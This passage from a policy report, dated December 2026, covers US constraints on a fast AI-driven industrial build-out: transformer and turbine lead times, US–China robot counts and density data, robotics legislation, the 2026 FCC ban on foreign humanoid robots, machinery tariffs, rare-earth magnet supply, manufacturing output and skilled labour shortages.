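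China needs most of this power for the rest of its economy and has fewer advanced chips to run, so the gap doesn't give it a lead in AI today. The gap would matter more in an industrial explosion, when electricity would probably limit how fast factories and robots could multiply. The United States has roughly 1,300 gigawatts of large-scale capacity. Adding 53 gigawatts a year would double that in about 25 years, even if no plant closed. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* estimates that US energy output would double in 4.3 years under full automation.

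### Power for a one-gigawatt site

In this example, the owner of a data center that needs one gigawatt around the clock orders everything in early December 2026. The example assumes that each large gas turbine is paired with a steam turbine that runs on its waste heat, and that each pair produces 600 megawatts through one generator. It also assumes that transformers take as long to arrive as they did in 2025, and that turbines take five years.

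| Equipment | Number needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | 2, or 3 to keep full power when one is out of service | December 2031 |
| Generator transformers | 1 for each gas turbine | September 2029 |
| Large substation transformers (300 megavolt-amperes each) | 4, plus a spare | May 2029 |
| Small transformers inside the site (2.5 megavolt-amperes each) | More than 420 | Around the end of 2027, if they take a year |

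A one-gigawatt site needs four transformers rated at 300 megavolt-amperes each. Electrical equipment has to carry slightly more than the power that customers use, so the site requires about 1,053 megavolt-amperes of capacity, the equivalent of 3.5 transformers.

A site that takes power from the grid needs the substation transformers but not the turbines. It could open in late 2029, allowing some months for installation, if the region had power to spare. A site that relies on its own large turbines would open in 2032 at the earliest.

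Faster grid studies barely change these dates if the developer orders transformers on the day it applies for a connection, because the study will finish long before the transformers arrive whether it takes 90 days or a year. But a cautious developer may wait for the result before ordering, because the study determines what equipment to buy.

Large cloud companies can improve their own supply by reserving factory slots years ahead or buying equipment from canceled projects, but the country's total supply still depends on what the factories can make. Three large gas turbines have a capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, not counting their steam turbines. GE Vernova's planned output in 2028 would therefore supply about 20 sites a year with three turbines each, if none of the turbines went to utilities or foreign buyers.

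### What flexible demand and on-site power can replace

Flexible demand can replace some of the power plants that run only when demand is highest. A grid has to be large enough for the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, so much of it is idle the rest of the time. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that US grids could serve 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers cut their yearly use by 0.25 percent, the equivalent of shutting down completely for about 22 hours a year.

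This arrangement suits AI very well because a company could pause training, move work to another region or run on batteries during those hours. In a short takeoff, idle capacity could be the largest source of extra power, because the power plants already exist. But the estimate ignores transmission limits, and a data center at the end of a crowded line would still need upgrades as well as its own transformers. Each gigawatt of flexible demand also uses up some of the idle capacity, so the method can't support years of rapid growth.

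On-site generation can replace distant power plants and some of the lines that connect them, but large turbines are also in short supply. Smaller turbines, gas engines and fuel cells usually arrive sooner, but they tend to use more fuel or cost more for the same power. A one-gigawatt site using 50-megawatt turbines would need at least 20 of them, plus spares.

The two approaches work best together. Under rules that FERC (2026) revised in June, PJM must offer data centers that share a site with a power plant a choice of transmission services. These include one that covers only a fixed amount of grid power and one that PJM can interrupt. A data center with generators for its most important work could accept interruptions to the rest and start up before the grid upgrades were finished.

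## Robots and industrial machinery

Turbines, transformers and chipmaking tools are made using other machines, and China has about five times as many factory robots as the United States. By December 2026, the US government had blocked new foreign-made humanoid robots and raised the possibility of tariffs on other machinery, but it had not published a strategy for putting more robots into American factories.

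### How many robots each country uses

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body, publishes the standard counts of industrial robots, which are mostly programmable arms that weld, lift or assemble. The IFR's *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025) provides the figures for 2024, and its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* provides those for 2025.

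| Measure | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in use, 2024 | 2,027,200 | 393,700 | 5.1 to 1 |
| Robots installed in 2024 | 295,000 | 34,200 | 8.6 to 1 |
| Robots installed in 2025 | 354,000 | Almost 38,500 | 9.2 to 1 |

Installation figures understate how fast the gap is growing, because many new American robots replace old ones. The number of robots in use in the United States rose by 3 percent in 2024, or about 11,000, so roughly two-thirds of that year's installations must have replaced retired machines. China's total rose by about 270,000, so nearly all of its new robots added to the total. China's net increase was more than 20 times that of the United States.

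China and the United States also use their robots in different industries. The Chinese figures below come from Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), and the American figures are preliminary counts from the International Federation of Robotics.

| Industry | Installed in China, 2025 | Installed in the US, 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 78,900 | 13,500 | 6 to 1 |
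| Metal and machinery | 78,700 | About 3,000 | 26 to 1 |
| Electrical and electronics | 96,400 | About 3,000 | 32 to 1 |

American carmakers use robots fairly heavily, but the United States is much further behind in metal, machinery and electrical goods, the industries that would have to grow first in an industrial explosion. China's metal and machinery firms installed 44 percent more robots in 2025 than in 2024.

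### Why figures for robot density conflict

Robot density is the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. For years, figures from the International Federation of Robotics showed China ahead of the United States, by 470 to 295 in 2023. The federation now puts China at 166 for 2024, 22nd in the world, and the United States at 307, eighth. China's figure fell because the federation changed its count of Chinese workers, using updated data from China's statistics bureau, not because China had fewer robots.

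*China's Robot Density is Overstated*, a blog post by ameliakmichael, explains what was wrong with the International Federation of Robotics' (IFR) old figure of 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in China. China had about 1.76 million robots in 2023, so that figure implies only 37 million manufacturing workers. This is close to the 35.8 million manufacturing employees that China's statistical yearbook lists under "urban non-private units", a category left over from the planned economy. It omits private companies, where most factory employees now work. The IFR's method is behind a paywall, so its use of this category is an inference, though a convincing one. China's 2023 economic census counted 105 million manufacturing employees, plus 18 million self-employed people. Dividing the robots by the 105 million employees gives a density of 167 per 10,000.

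That figure almost matches the IFR's new one, though partly by coincidence, because they are for different years. China had 2.03 million robots in 2024, so a density of 166 implies about 122 million workers, and the IFR now seems to include the self-employed. If it counted only employees, China's density in 2024 would be about 193, still well below the American figure.

The old number is still in use. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026), a CSIS feature, gives 166 in one passage, then compares 470 with 295 in another to argue that the United States has an automation gap.

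Robot density measures how much a typical factory relies on robots, and by this measure American manufacturing is well automated for its size. The United States is ahead of China, but China's density rose 17 percent in 2024 while the American figure rose 4 percent. If both continued at those rates, China would pass the United States around 2030. Jeff Burnstein, who heads the US robotics trade association, also expects China to advance quickly, according to The Robot Report.

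In an AI takeoff, the total number of robots would matter more than robot density, because the total limits how much a country can make. If robots could help build more robots and the stock doubled every year, a country with five times as many robots as its rival would be more than two years ahead. A fivefold lead in today's industrial arms would be worth less than that, since most do one narrow task and need people to set them up for another.

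### Who makes the robots

Chinese companies sold 195,000 industrial robots in China in 2025, or 55 percent of the total. Their share was down from 57 percent in 2024 because foreign suppliers' installations grew by 27 percent, compared with 15 percent for Chinese companies. Ten years ago China imported nearly three-quarters of its robots, according to Grant-Chapman and colleagues. Japanese and European brands still supply most of the robots in Chinese car plants, while Chinese brands supply 80 percent of those in food and drink factories. Grant-Chapman and colleagues caution that Chinese firms have reasons to exaggerate purchases and sales, since larger numbers can attract subsidies and investors.

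The United States imports most of its industrial robots, mainly from Japan and Germany, and none of the ten largest industrial robot companies has its headquarters in the United States. Japan imports only about 2 percent of the robots it installs, according to *Robotics Roadmaps from Around the World*, an overview by the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society. FANUC of Japan, ABB of Switzerland and the American company Teradyne recently announced investments of tens of millions of dollars to expand in Michigan. These investments are much smaller than the billions of dollars that companies are spending on chip factories.

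China's advantage comes partly from public money. Reuters counted more than $20 billion of support for robotics in late 2024 and early 2025, including grants, loans and tax credits. Cities also subsidize buyers. Guangzhou began paying 20 percent of the price of locally made robots in 2014. But Grant-Chapman and colleagues think commercial factors matter more. Chinese robot makers can buy motors, sensors and batteries from nearby suppliers, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the materials for a robot arm cost less than half as much in China as in the United States.

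Humanoid robots are a much smaller business. Chinese companies made most of the roughly 16,000 sold in 2025. In many of their published demonstrations, a person controls the robot remotely. Factory owners may also decide that simpler machines are good enough.

### Proposals for a national robotics strategy

The Association for Advancing Automation (A3), the trade group that Burnstein leads, brought robot makers to Congress in March 2025 to ask for a national strategy. It argued that without one the United States would lose "the AI race" as well as the robotics race, Fortune reported. Burnstein (2026), in *Statement before the Subcommittee on Research and Technology*, gave a House panel the full list of requests that April:

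- a central robotics office, probably in the White House, working with a national commission
- tax credits and faster write-offs for companies that buy robots, covering installation and training as well as the machine
- larger agency budgets for buying robots, so that the government becomes an early customer
- federal money for training, especially for state programs that already work
- research grants like those of the National Robotics Initiative, which ran from 2012 to 2022, and a public finance corporation for manufacturers
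- new safety standards for robots that walk and work near people

In testimony, Burnstein asked only that agencies buy more American robots. Some summaries describe this as a requirement, which would be less realistic because few American companies make standard industrial arms.

Burnstein gave no cost for the plan, but the tax credit would probably be one of the largest items. As a rough illustration, if each robot cost $100,000 with installation and the government refunded 20 percent, a credit on the 38,500 robots installed in 2025 would cost $770 million a year. If the credit persuaded companies to install 10 percent more robots, it would cost $847 million, or $220,000 for each of the 3,850 additional robots. Most of the money would go to companies that would have bought robots anyway. Limiting the credit to first-time buyers or small firms would avoid much of that waste.

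Part of this request is already law. The tax law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the year they start using it. The deduction applies equally to imported and American machines.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) called for mass adoption of industrial robots and tougher restrictions on Chinese technology in a 2025 memo on a national robotics strategy, according to IEEE RAS. SCSP has since set up a commission on robots in manufacturing, with members from General Motors, Boston Dynamics, Nvidia and MIT. In the CSIS feature, Grant-Chapman and colleagues doubt that investing in the domestic industry alone could improve the US position in the short term, because the industry starts from so little. They recommend closer cooperation with Japanese and European robot makers.

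A shortage of robot data is holding back the AI that controls robots, but none of A3's six points would create a shared pool of it. Language models learn from text already on the internet, whereas someone has to record how a robot arm moves and what it touches. China has a national center that encourages companies to contribute their recordings to a common pool. An American version might cost little compared with tax credits, but companies that regard their data as an advantage would be reluctant to share it.

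Members of Congress have proposed a commission to study the problem before spending money on it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, Jennifer McClellan and Bob Latta introduced the National Commission on Robotics Act in February 2026, according to Rep. McClellan's office (2026). Senators Dave McCormick and John Hickenlooper introduced the U.S. Senate's *National Commission on Robotics Act* (2026) in June. The House bill would create an 18-member commission to examine competitiveness, investment, workers and supply chains, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The commission would sit in the Commerce Department and deliver an interim report within one year and a final report within two, according to PolicyRisk's *National Commission on Robotics Act*. Supporters also submitted versions as amendments to other House bills in September 2025 and June 2026.

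Even if Congress passed the bill in early 2027, the commission's final report would not arrive until 2029. The commission would have no power to buy robots or fund their purchase. Its main benefit could be to build bipartisan support for later programs, since the bill has both Republican and Democratic sponsors. An executive order could create a coordinating office much sooner.

IEEE RAS attributes the lack of a strategy to fragmentation more than to a shortage of money. The National Science Foundation, NASA, the Energy Department and the military each fund robots for their own purposes. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, for example, but drones and military vehicles do little to help a company automate a machine shop.

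### What the administration did between 2025 and December 2026

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick met the heads of robotics companies in 2025. That December, Politico reported that the administration was considering an executive order on robotics for 2026. The Commerce Department planned a meeting on March 10, 2026, for manufacturers of industrial robots and humanoids to discuss supply chains and policy, according to Semafor, which had seen the invitation. The AI Action Plan had recommended this kind of meeting. A department spokesperson said the meeting was not meant to overlap with the work on tariffs.

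In April, Burnstein told Congress that the executive order was still under consideration and that no federal agency regularly dealt with the industry. As of early December 2026, the administration had issued neither the order nor a national strategy. Diplomacy may explain the delay. Before Trump's planned trip to China in April, Semafor suggested that the White House might not want to upset Beijing by targeting an industry that China considers a priority.

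The administration moved faster on imports, where it could use existing laws and didn't need money from Congress. It banned new foreign humanoid robots in July and issued a national security finding on industrial machinery in October.

### The July 2026 ban on foreign-made humanoids

The ban relies on the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, which requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to keep a "Covered List" of equipment that national security officials consider an unacceptable risk. Equipment on the list cannot receive new FCC authorizations, which most devices that send or receive radio signals need before companies can import, advertise or sell them.

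On July 27, 2026, a group of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC a finding on robots, and the FCC added them to the list the next day (FCC, 2026). The agencies warned that foreign governments could spy on Americans through connected robots or take control of the robots remotely. They also objected to dependence on foreign suppliers, which better cybersecurity would not address.

The ban covers "advanced robotic devices", which include humanoids, four-legged robots and autonomous mobile robots, according to the law firm Steptoe. Autonomous mobile robots may matter most to businesses at present, because warehouses and factories use them to move goods. The ban depends on where a robot is made, so it covers robots made in Japan as well as China, including those American companies make abroad. Lawyers nonetheless widely understand China to be the target, according to Morrison Foerster's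 *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*.

There are several exceptions:

- Owners can keep using robots they have already bought, and companies can still sell models that the FCC authorized before the ban.
- Sales to the federal government are exempt, according to Quartz (2026).
- Industrial arms, stationary robots and robots under 4.4 pounds are exempt, according to humanoid.guide's *FCC humanoid robot ban blocks future foreign made models*.
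- The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, can approve a particular robot or a whole class of them.

The exemption for robotic arms spares most of the robots that American factories buy. The government exemption is harder to explain, because it lets agencies buy machines that the government considers a security risk. A bill called the American Security Robotics Act would bar federal agencies from buying or operating humanoid robots and ground vehicles made by foreign adversaries.

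The FCC's entry for drones lists critical components as well as complete aircraft, but its entry for robots lists only the devices. American humanoid makers can therefore probably keep buying Chinese motors and gears, although this could depend on how officials apply the definition of "foreign-produced". Buying these parts would keep American prices down but leave the makers dependent on Chinese suppliers.

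The ban will take effect gradually, as companies replace the models that already have authorization. It gives American companies such as Figure, Agility and Apptronik a protected home market, which may make it easier for them to raise money for factories. But researchers and businesses won't be able to buy the newest inexpensive Chinese robots, and American companies may feel less pressure to match Chinese prices.

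The same notice banned new models of foreign-made power inverters, which convert electricity from solar panels and batteries into a form the grid can use. The Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security can approve exceptions. If approvals are slow, the ban could delay some of the quickest sources of new power for data centers.

### The October 2026 proclamation

The Section 232 investigation that the Commerce Department opened on September 2, 2025 covers robots and the machines a country needs to make other machines. According to 凤凰网's *特朗普认定进口威胁国家安全，却暂缓加税，为制造业成本留出缓冲* (2026), these include computer-controlled machines that mill, turn and grind metal, as well as stamping presses, industrial furnaces and laser cutters. The investigation also covers parts and components.

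On October 28, 2026, Trump accepted the Commerce Department's finding that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. In his proclamation, he said that American companies make too few of these machines for defense needs and that components from unnamed foreign entities carry cybersecurity risks. The proclamation imposes no tariff (Stan, 2026, *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*). Instead, Lutnick and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, must negotiate with trading partners of their choice and update Trump by April 26, 2027. If the talks fail, Trump could impose tariffs, quotas or fees, or create a program to encourage investment in US production.

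This was the third time in about three months that Trump had responded to a Section 232 finding with talks, after the findings on wind turbines and commercial aircraft, according to 商傳媒's *美國評估進口機器人威脅國安 川普暫不課關稅尋求協商* (2026). The delay also pushed any decision past the November elections, in which the cost of living was a leading issue.

Companies read the proclamation as a sign of where policy is going. Brendan Schulman, head of government relations at Boston Dynamics, said it strongly suggested that the government would support a domestic supply chain. Ash Sharma of the research firm Interact Analysis said it should not be read as a robot tariff today. The effect on companies choosing equipment now is less certain, because the threat of a tariff could lead some to buy early and others to put off a new factory until they know what its machines will cost.

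### Whether import limits would help or hurt factories

Companies that make robots and companies that use them have different interests. 商傳媒 reported that the United States produced about $86 billion of robots and industrial machinery in 2024, while the factories that depend on such equipment shipped about $7.1 trillion of goods. A policy that protects machine makers could therefore do more harm than good even if it raised users' costs only slightly.

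Supporters of restrictions argue that American companies can't compete with subsidized Chinese ones. The chief executive of Standard Bots, an American maker of industrial robots, told a congressional committee that the government should consider tariffs or a ban on Chinese robots. The think tank ITIF, which opposes the chip tariffs, wants to sharply limit or ban Chinese robots. Delaying a ban could also make it more expensive, because factories that had already bought Chinese robots would need Chinese parts and software to keep them running. China's share of world industrial robot exports rose from 5.9 percent in 2020 to 16.7 percent in 2024.

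Burnstein represents both sellers and buyers of robots, and he is mainly worried about tariffs on robots from allies. He told Congress that robots from Japan, South Korea and Germany help American factories compete, and that higher prices would discourage small and medium-sized companies from automating. Other critics say that new tariffs on machinery would work against the administration's manufacturing goals, the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reported.

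In a hypothetical example, a factory buys a $100,000 imported robot arm and spends $200,000 on installation, tools and programming. The system saves $100,000 a year.

| Policy | Total cost | Time to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|
| No tariff | $300,000 | 36 months |
| 25% tariff on the arm | $325,000 | 39 months |
| 25% tariff on the arm and on $100,000 of imported tools | $350,000 | 42 months |
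| No tariff, 20% tax credit on the whole system | $240,000 | 29 months |
| 25% tariff on the arm, 20% tax credit on the whole system | $260,000 | 31 months |

A tariff on robots alone would cause a fairly short delay, because the robot arm is only part of a project's cost. A tax credit could more than offset that delay. A tariff would burden machine tool buyers more, because the imported machine can be most of the cost, and a 25 percent tariff could add nearly 25 percent to the total.

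So far there is little sign that trade conflict has stopped companies from buying robots. In September 2025 the International Federation of Robotics warned that uncertainty and trade tensions would burden the US market in the short term, and it expected installations in Canada to keep falling. But installations rose 12 percent in the United States and 5 percent in Canada in 2025, although broad US tariffs were in force for much of the year. They might have grown faster without the tariffs, and one year of growth is weak evidence of how a higher tariff aimed specifically at machinery would affect them.

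Tariffs would also do little to create an American robot industry. If materials for an arm cost more than twice as much in the United States as in China, a 25 percent tariff would fall far short of the difference. A tariff on components could hurt American robot makers, because they import many of their parts. Robert Little, a former robotics strategist at the components maker Novanta, is particularly worried about the domestic supply of sensors, precision gears and actuators, the units that move a robot's joints.

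Which countries a tariff covers probably matters more than its rate. Chinese robots don't yet have a significant foothold in American factories, according to Semafor, so restricting them would cost most users little today. Grant-Chapman and colleagues say many companies already import them, which suggests the cost would rise over time. A tariff on every country would fall mainly on Japanese and European machines, which American factories can't quickly replace. The October proclamation leaves both options open.

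A broad tariff on robots and machine tools would be counterproductive before a short AI takeoff, because companies would import fewer machines and so have fewer when production had to grow. In a longer takeoff, a domestic industry could be valuable, particularly if a conflict interrupted shipments from Asia. The government could help build that industry by buying its machines or supporting component factories, without making machines more expensive for other buyers.

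### From a robot joint to a rare-earth magnet

A typical humanoid joint contains an electric motor, a reducer that lowers the motor's speed to increase its turning force, bearings and a sensor that measures position. Inside the motor, an electric current in copper coils pushes against permanent magnets and turns the shaft. The strongest common magnets are made mainly of neodymium, iron and boron. Manufacturers often add a little dysprosium or terbium so the magnets stay strong when the motor gets hot.

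A motor with weaker magnets would have to be larger to produce the same force. That is a nuisance in a factory conveyor but a serious problem in a robot's arm, because each joint has to lift the motors beyond it.

Making the magnet takes several steps:

1. A mine digs up ore and concentrates the rare earths in it.
2. A chemical plant separates the individual elements, which is difficult because they behave so much alike.
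3. Another plant turns the separated oxides into metal and mixes the alloy.
4. A magnet factory grinds the alloy into powder, presses it in a magnetic field, heats it until it becomes solid, and then cuts and coats the pieces.

China mines about 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths, refines about 90 percent, and makes more than 90 percent of the finished magnets, according to the International Energy Agency. A new American mine does little to reduce US dependence on China if its ore has to go there to be refined and made into magnets. Dysprosium is probably the hardest material to replace, since China refines nearly all of it.

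On April 4, 2025, in response to US tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. China's magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford had to stop production at a Chicago plant for a week. Elon Musk said the controls had affected Tesla's Optimus humanoid because China wanted assurances that the magnets were not for military use.

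In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, which would have covered some products made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It suspended these controls until November 10, 2026, as part of a truce with Trump, but kept the April licensing system. That system lets China slow American robot production without stopping all trade, by delaying licenses or refusing them to particular buyers.

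The US government has responded with some of its most direct industrial support.

| Company | Federal support | Planned production |
|---|---|---|
| MP Materials | $400 million for shares, a $150 million loan, and price and purchase guarantees for ten years | About 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year, with a new plant due to start in 2028 |
| Vulcan Elements | A $620 million loan, and $50 million of CHIPS Act money in return for shares | Up to 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year |
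| USA Rare Earth | A proposed $277 million grant and $1.3 billion loan, in return for shares | A mine in Texas and a magnet plant in Oklahoma |

MP Materials runs the country's main rare-earth mine, at Mountain Pass in California, and has begun making magnets in Texas. The Defense Department guaranteed it at least $110 per kilogram for its neodymium and praseodymium. If the market price were $60, the government would pay the remaining $50. This protects the company if Chinese producers cut their prices to drive it out of business, a risk that a one-time grant doesn't cover. The department also promised that buyers would take all the magnets from the new plant for ten years.

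These guarantees address the problem more directly than a tariff on robots does, because they pay for a scarce part without raising the price of imported machines. The planned quantities are also large. If each humanoid needed 3 kilograms of magnets (an assumed figure), 10,000 tonnes would be enough for about 3.3 million. Denain and Rivière estimate that world production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030. But cars, weapons and wind turbines would compete for the same magnets, and Mountain Pass ore contains very little dysprosium. The government's $150 million loan to MP Materials is for equipment to separate the heavier elements.

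The new MP plant would open too late for most of a two-year takeoff that began in December 2026. A stockpile could cover part of that period fairly cheaply. Magnets for a million humanoids would weigh 3,000 tonnes and cost $300 million at an assumed $100 per kilogram. But motor makers need magnets in particular shapes, so the government would probably have to store alloy instead, and American factories would still need the capacity to turn it into magnets.

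## What happened to US manufacturing, and the case for relying on allies

By late 2026 American factories were making far more chips than a year earlier but only slightly more of most other goods. National figures can't show whether a shortage of a particular good, such as magnets or transformers, has eased, but they are a better test of whether the broad industrial revival that advocates of reindustrialization want has begun.

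### Output, capacity and jobs

US factory output grew 3.25 percent from December 2022 to October 2026, or less than 1 percent a year, according to the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026). These figures include the November 2026 correction. The Federal Reserve estimates output monthly and corrects its estimates once a year, when fuller surveys arrive. The correction cut growth since January 2025 from 4 percent to 2.6 percent, according to Chinn's *Manufacturing Triumph Not So Triumphant* (2026).

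Most of the detail by industry comes from the October 16 release of the same series, the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026), which predates the correction.

| Industry | Change in output, September 2025 to September 2026 |
|---|---|
| All manufacturing | +1.1% |
| Manufacturing without high-tech industries | +0.7% |
| Semiconductors and related components | +19.9% |
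| Computers and electronic products | +9.5% |
| Machinery | +6.9% |
| Electrical equipment and appliances | +5.4% |
| Motor vehicles and parts | −0.8% |
| Chemicals | −1.3% |

The high-tech group, which consists of chips, computers and communications equipment, makes up less than 3 percent of manufacturing but supplied nearly half of the year's growth. The gains in machinery and electrical equipment are encouraging too, since both would be scarce in an industrial explosion. But these figures are volatile. Electrical equipment output fell 2.4 percent in October, according to Bureaucracy Times' *America's Manufacturing Recovery Is Uneven as Factory Construction Falls* (2026). Car production jumped that month, which helped double the yearly growth rate for all manufacturing to 2.2 percent.

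Capacity, the most that factories could sustainably produce, has grown by about 0.5 percent a year since 2023, compared with a long-run average of 2 percent. That is an improvement on 2008 to 2022, when it shrank by 0.5 percent a year. The Federal Reserve expects growth of 1 percent in 2026, a rate at which capacity would take about 70 years to double.

Existing US factories could produce more without any new buildings. They used 77.1 percent of their capacity in October 2026, while in the late 1980s they reached 85.5 percent. Returning to that level would raise output by about 11 percent, possibly within months. This would help at the start of an AI takeoff only if the factories with spare capacity made the goods that were needed, since a paper mill, for example, can't switch to making electrical transformers.

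Factory employment has recovered a little. Factories added 13,000 jobs in November, although total US employment fell by 6,000 (Smith, *November Jobs Report*, 2026). Manufacturers have added 117,000 jobs since a low in December 2025 (每日经济新闻, *美国11月制造业就业人数增加1.3万人 半导体行业增加3000人*, 2026), which is just under 1 percent of the factory workforce.

White House economists credited tariffs and reshoring policies for 72,000 new factory jobs in 2026, according to *Key American industry seeing blue-collar jobs boom* (D'Abrosca, 2026). *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?* (Chinn, 2026) casts doubt on this claim, because data from the payroll company ADP show almost no growth in factory jobs and even the official series shows very little recovery among production workers. For AI competition, jobs are a poor measure of success because a highly automated fab can add a lot of output with few workers.

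### Factory construction and investment pledges

Spending on factory buildings rose sharply under Biden. Adjusted for inflation, it rose by about a quarter in 2022, just over half in 2023 and a fifth in 2024, according to Bureaucracy Times, then fell by 13 percent in 2025. It was still about twice its 2021 level. Chip and electronics plants accounted for more than half of the spending at the peak.

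The decline continued in 2026, and by September companies were spending on factory construction at an annual rate of $167.2 billion, down from $203.7 billion a year earlier. Some of that drop is expected because factories need fewer builders as they near completion, but companies may also be starting fewer projects. The totals don't show how much of the drop comes from each.

Equipment spending gives some support to the more optimistic view. Investment in industrial equipment grew at an annualized rate of 24.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, as one would expect if companies were filling new buildings with machines. But Bureaucracy Times notes that the figure includes buyers outside manufacturing and doesn't show where the machines were made.

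Many of the machines installed during the investment boom probably came from abroad. American output of business equipment in October 2026 was only 4.5 percent above its level in December 2022, less than half the increase that the Federal Reserve had previously estimated. American data centers also import most of their computing equipment. An investment boom can therefore give the country more machines without greatly expanding its capacity to make them.

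Trump claimed a much larger figure in June 2026, $19.1 trillion of investment commitments over the previous year, according to *Trump Claims $19.1 Trillion Investment Surge* (2026). By December he was claiming $22 trillion, and News Made Clear's *Trump says $22 trillion is being invested. How much has been spent?* (2026) found that measured investment fell far short of that. Private investment in the United States, including housing, totals a little over $5 trillion a year, so the pledges would equal about four years of it.

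Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, disputed an earlier total (Lincicome, 2026, *Trump's $18 Trillion Fantasy*). The White House website listed only about $9.6 trillion in late 2025. Such totals can mix new factories with data centers, purchases of American goods and projects that companies had already planned.

No independent group seems to have tracked whether every pledge on the list was paid. The closest precedent is an August 2024 Financial Times investigation of 114 large projects announced in the first year of Biden's industrial laws. It found that companies had delayed or paused projects worth $84 billion, out of a total of roughly $228 billion. Pledges can still lead to construction, as when TSMC broke ground on a large expansion in Arizona in December 2026, which the White House announced in *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological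 Dominance* (2026).

### Why the cause is hard to establish

Several things that affect manufacturing changed at about the same time. CHIPS Act money began reaching companies in late 2024. The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate by 1.75 percentage points between September 2024 and December 2025, which made factories cheaper to finance. Tariffs rose in 2025, and a tax law that July let companies deduct the cost of new equipment immediately. AI companies bought more chips and power equipment throughout the period.

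It is difficult to tell whether chip output rose because of subsidies, because of AI demand, or because fabs that companies began building in 2021 had opened. Tariffs are a less likely explanation, since the January 2026 chip tariff exempted nearly all US buyers. So although chipmaking is the fastest-growing industry, its growth is weak evidence for tariffs, the policy that White House economists credit most.

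Researchers get better evidence by comparing industries that a policy affected to different degrees, much as the study of CHIPS Act jobs compared counties.

### How tariffs on inputs affected factories

Trump's 2018 tariffs allow such a comparison. In a 2019 paper, Federal Reserve economists Aaron Flaaen and Justin Pierce measured how much the tariffs protected each manufacturing industry from imports, how much they raised the cost of its materials and parts, and how much of its exports faced retaliation. They then compared what happened to jobs in industries more and less exposed to these effects.

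The table shows their estimates for an industry that moves from low exposure (the 25th percentile) to high exposure (the 75th).

| Effect of the tariffs | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| Protection from imports | +0.3% |
| More expensive inputs | −1.1% |
| Retaliation against exports | −0.7% |
| Combined, with rounding | −1.4% |

More expensive inputs also led exposed manufacturers to raise their prices by about 4 percent. Like the county comparison, this method can't give a reliable national total.

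David Autor and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 by comparing local job markets. They found that the 2018 and 2019 tariffs neither raised nor lowered employment in the industries they protected, while foreign retaliation reduced employment, mostly in farming.

The damage can outlast the tariff. The economist Lydia Cox studied the steel tariffs that President Bush imposed in 2002 and lifted the next year. She found that American companies that used the affected steel lost export sales, and many of those sales didn't come back because foreign buyers had settled on other suppliers. A temporary tariff on metals could do the same to American makers of machine tools or electrical equipment.

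Supporters of tariffs can fairly object that most of this research covers only two or three years, and a new factory takes longer than that to build. The studies also don't count the value of a domestic supply in a war. But the protection effect in Flaaen and Pierce's results is small, and it would have to be several times larger to outweigh the harm from higher input costs and retaliation. That is a good reason to exempt from tariffs the parts and machines that new factories need.

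### Whether data centers compete with factories

Data centers and fabs need many of the same electricians, transformers and grid connections. The main electricians' union estimates that electrical work makes up 45 to 70 percent of data center construction costs, so even a few large sites can absorb much of a region's electrical workforce. Micron has delayed its New York fab, reportedly for lack of labor and supplies.

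Data centers and factories also compete for power and capital. A one-gigawatt data center uses as much electricity as several large fabs, and it may take the last spare capacity on a local grid. Cloud companies can pay for data centers out of their large profits, while a small parts maker usually has to borrow to expand.

The national figures don't clearly show that data centers are crowding out factories. Factory construction has fallen, which is consistent with crowding out, but investment in industrial equipment has grown quickly. Makers of transformers, switchgear and cooling equipment are also expanding, largely because of demand from AI companies, and their new plants could later serve other customers.

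The conflict would probably be sharper in an AI takeoff. If a month of extra computing were worth billions of dollars, AI companies could outbid almost anyone for electricians and transformers. Letting them do so might be sensible in a takeoff lasting under two years, because new factories would open too late to help. In a longer takeoff, the bidding could leave too few workers to build the machine tool and power equipment plants that later growth would depend on.

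### Skilled workers

In the United States, training an electrician takes longer than approving a data center. An apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so most people who start in December 2026 will finish in 2030 or 2031. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 81,000 openings for electricians each year, mainly to replace people who leave the trade. With national unemployment at 4.0 percent, employers also can't count on finding many idle workers.

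In April 2025 Trump told agencies to plan for more than a million new apprentices. The apprentices would help in a long takeoff if employers hired that many, but experienced workers have to supervise them, which limits how fast their numbers can grow. Tobin recommended expanding training together with faster automation and changes to high-skilled immigration.

Immigration could relieve labor shortages sooner, and it matters most for bringing in specialists who can install unfamiliar machines. About a quarter of US construction workers were born abroad. In September 2025 immigration agents detained 475 people at a battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia. More than 300 of them were South Koreans, some of whom had come to install equipment. Hyundai expected the raid to delay the plant by two to three months.

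The same month, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The administration argues that cheap foreign labor takes jobs from Americans and discourages employers from training them. But after the Georgia raid, Trump said that foreign companies should be able to bring in experts temporarily to teach American workers. That is close to the compromise TSMC reached with construction unions in Arizona, and it seems sensible. A foreign company will be reluctant to send its best technicians if it isn't sure the US will honor their visas.

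### Why factories adopt automation slowly

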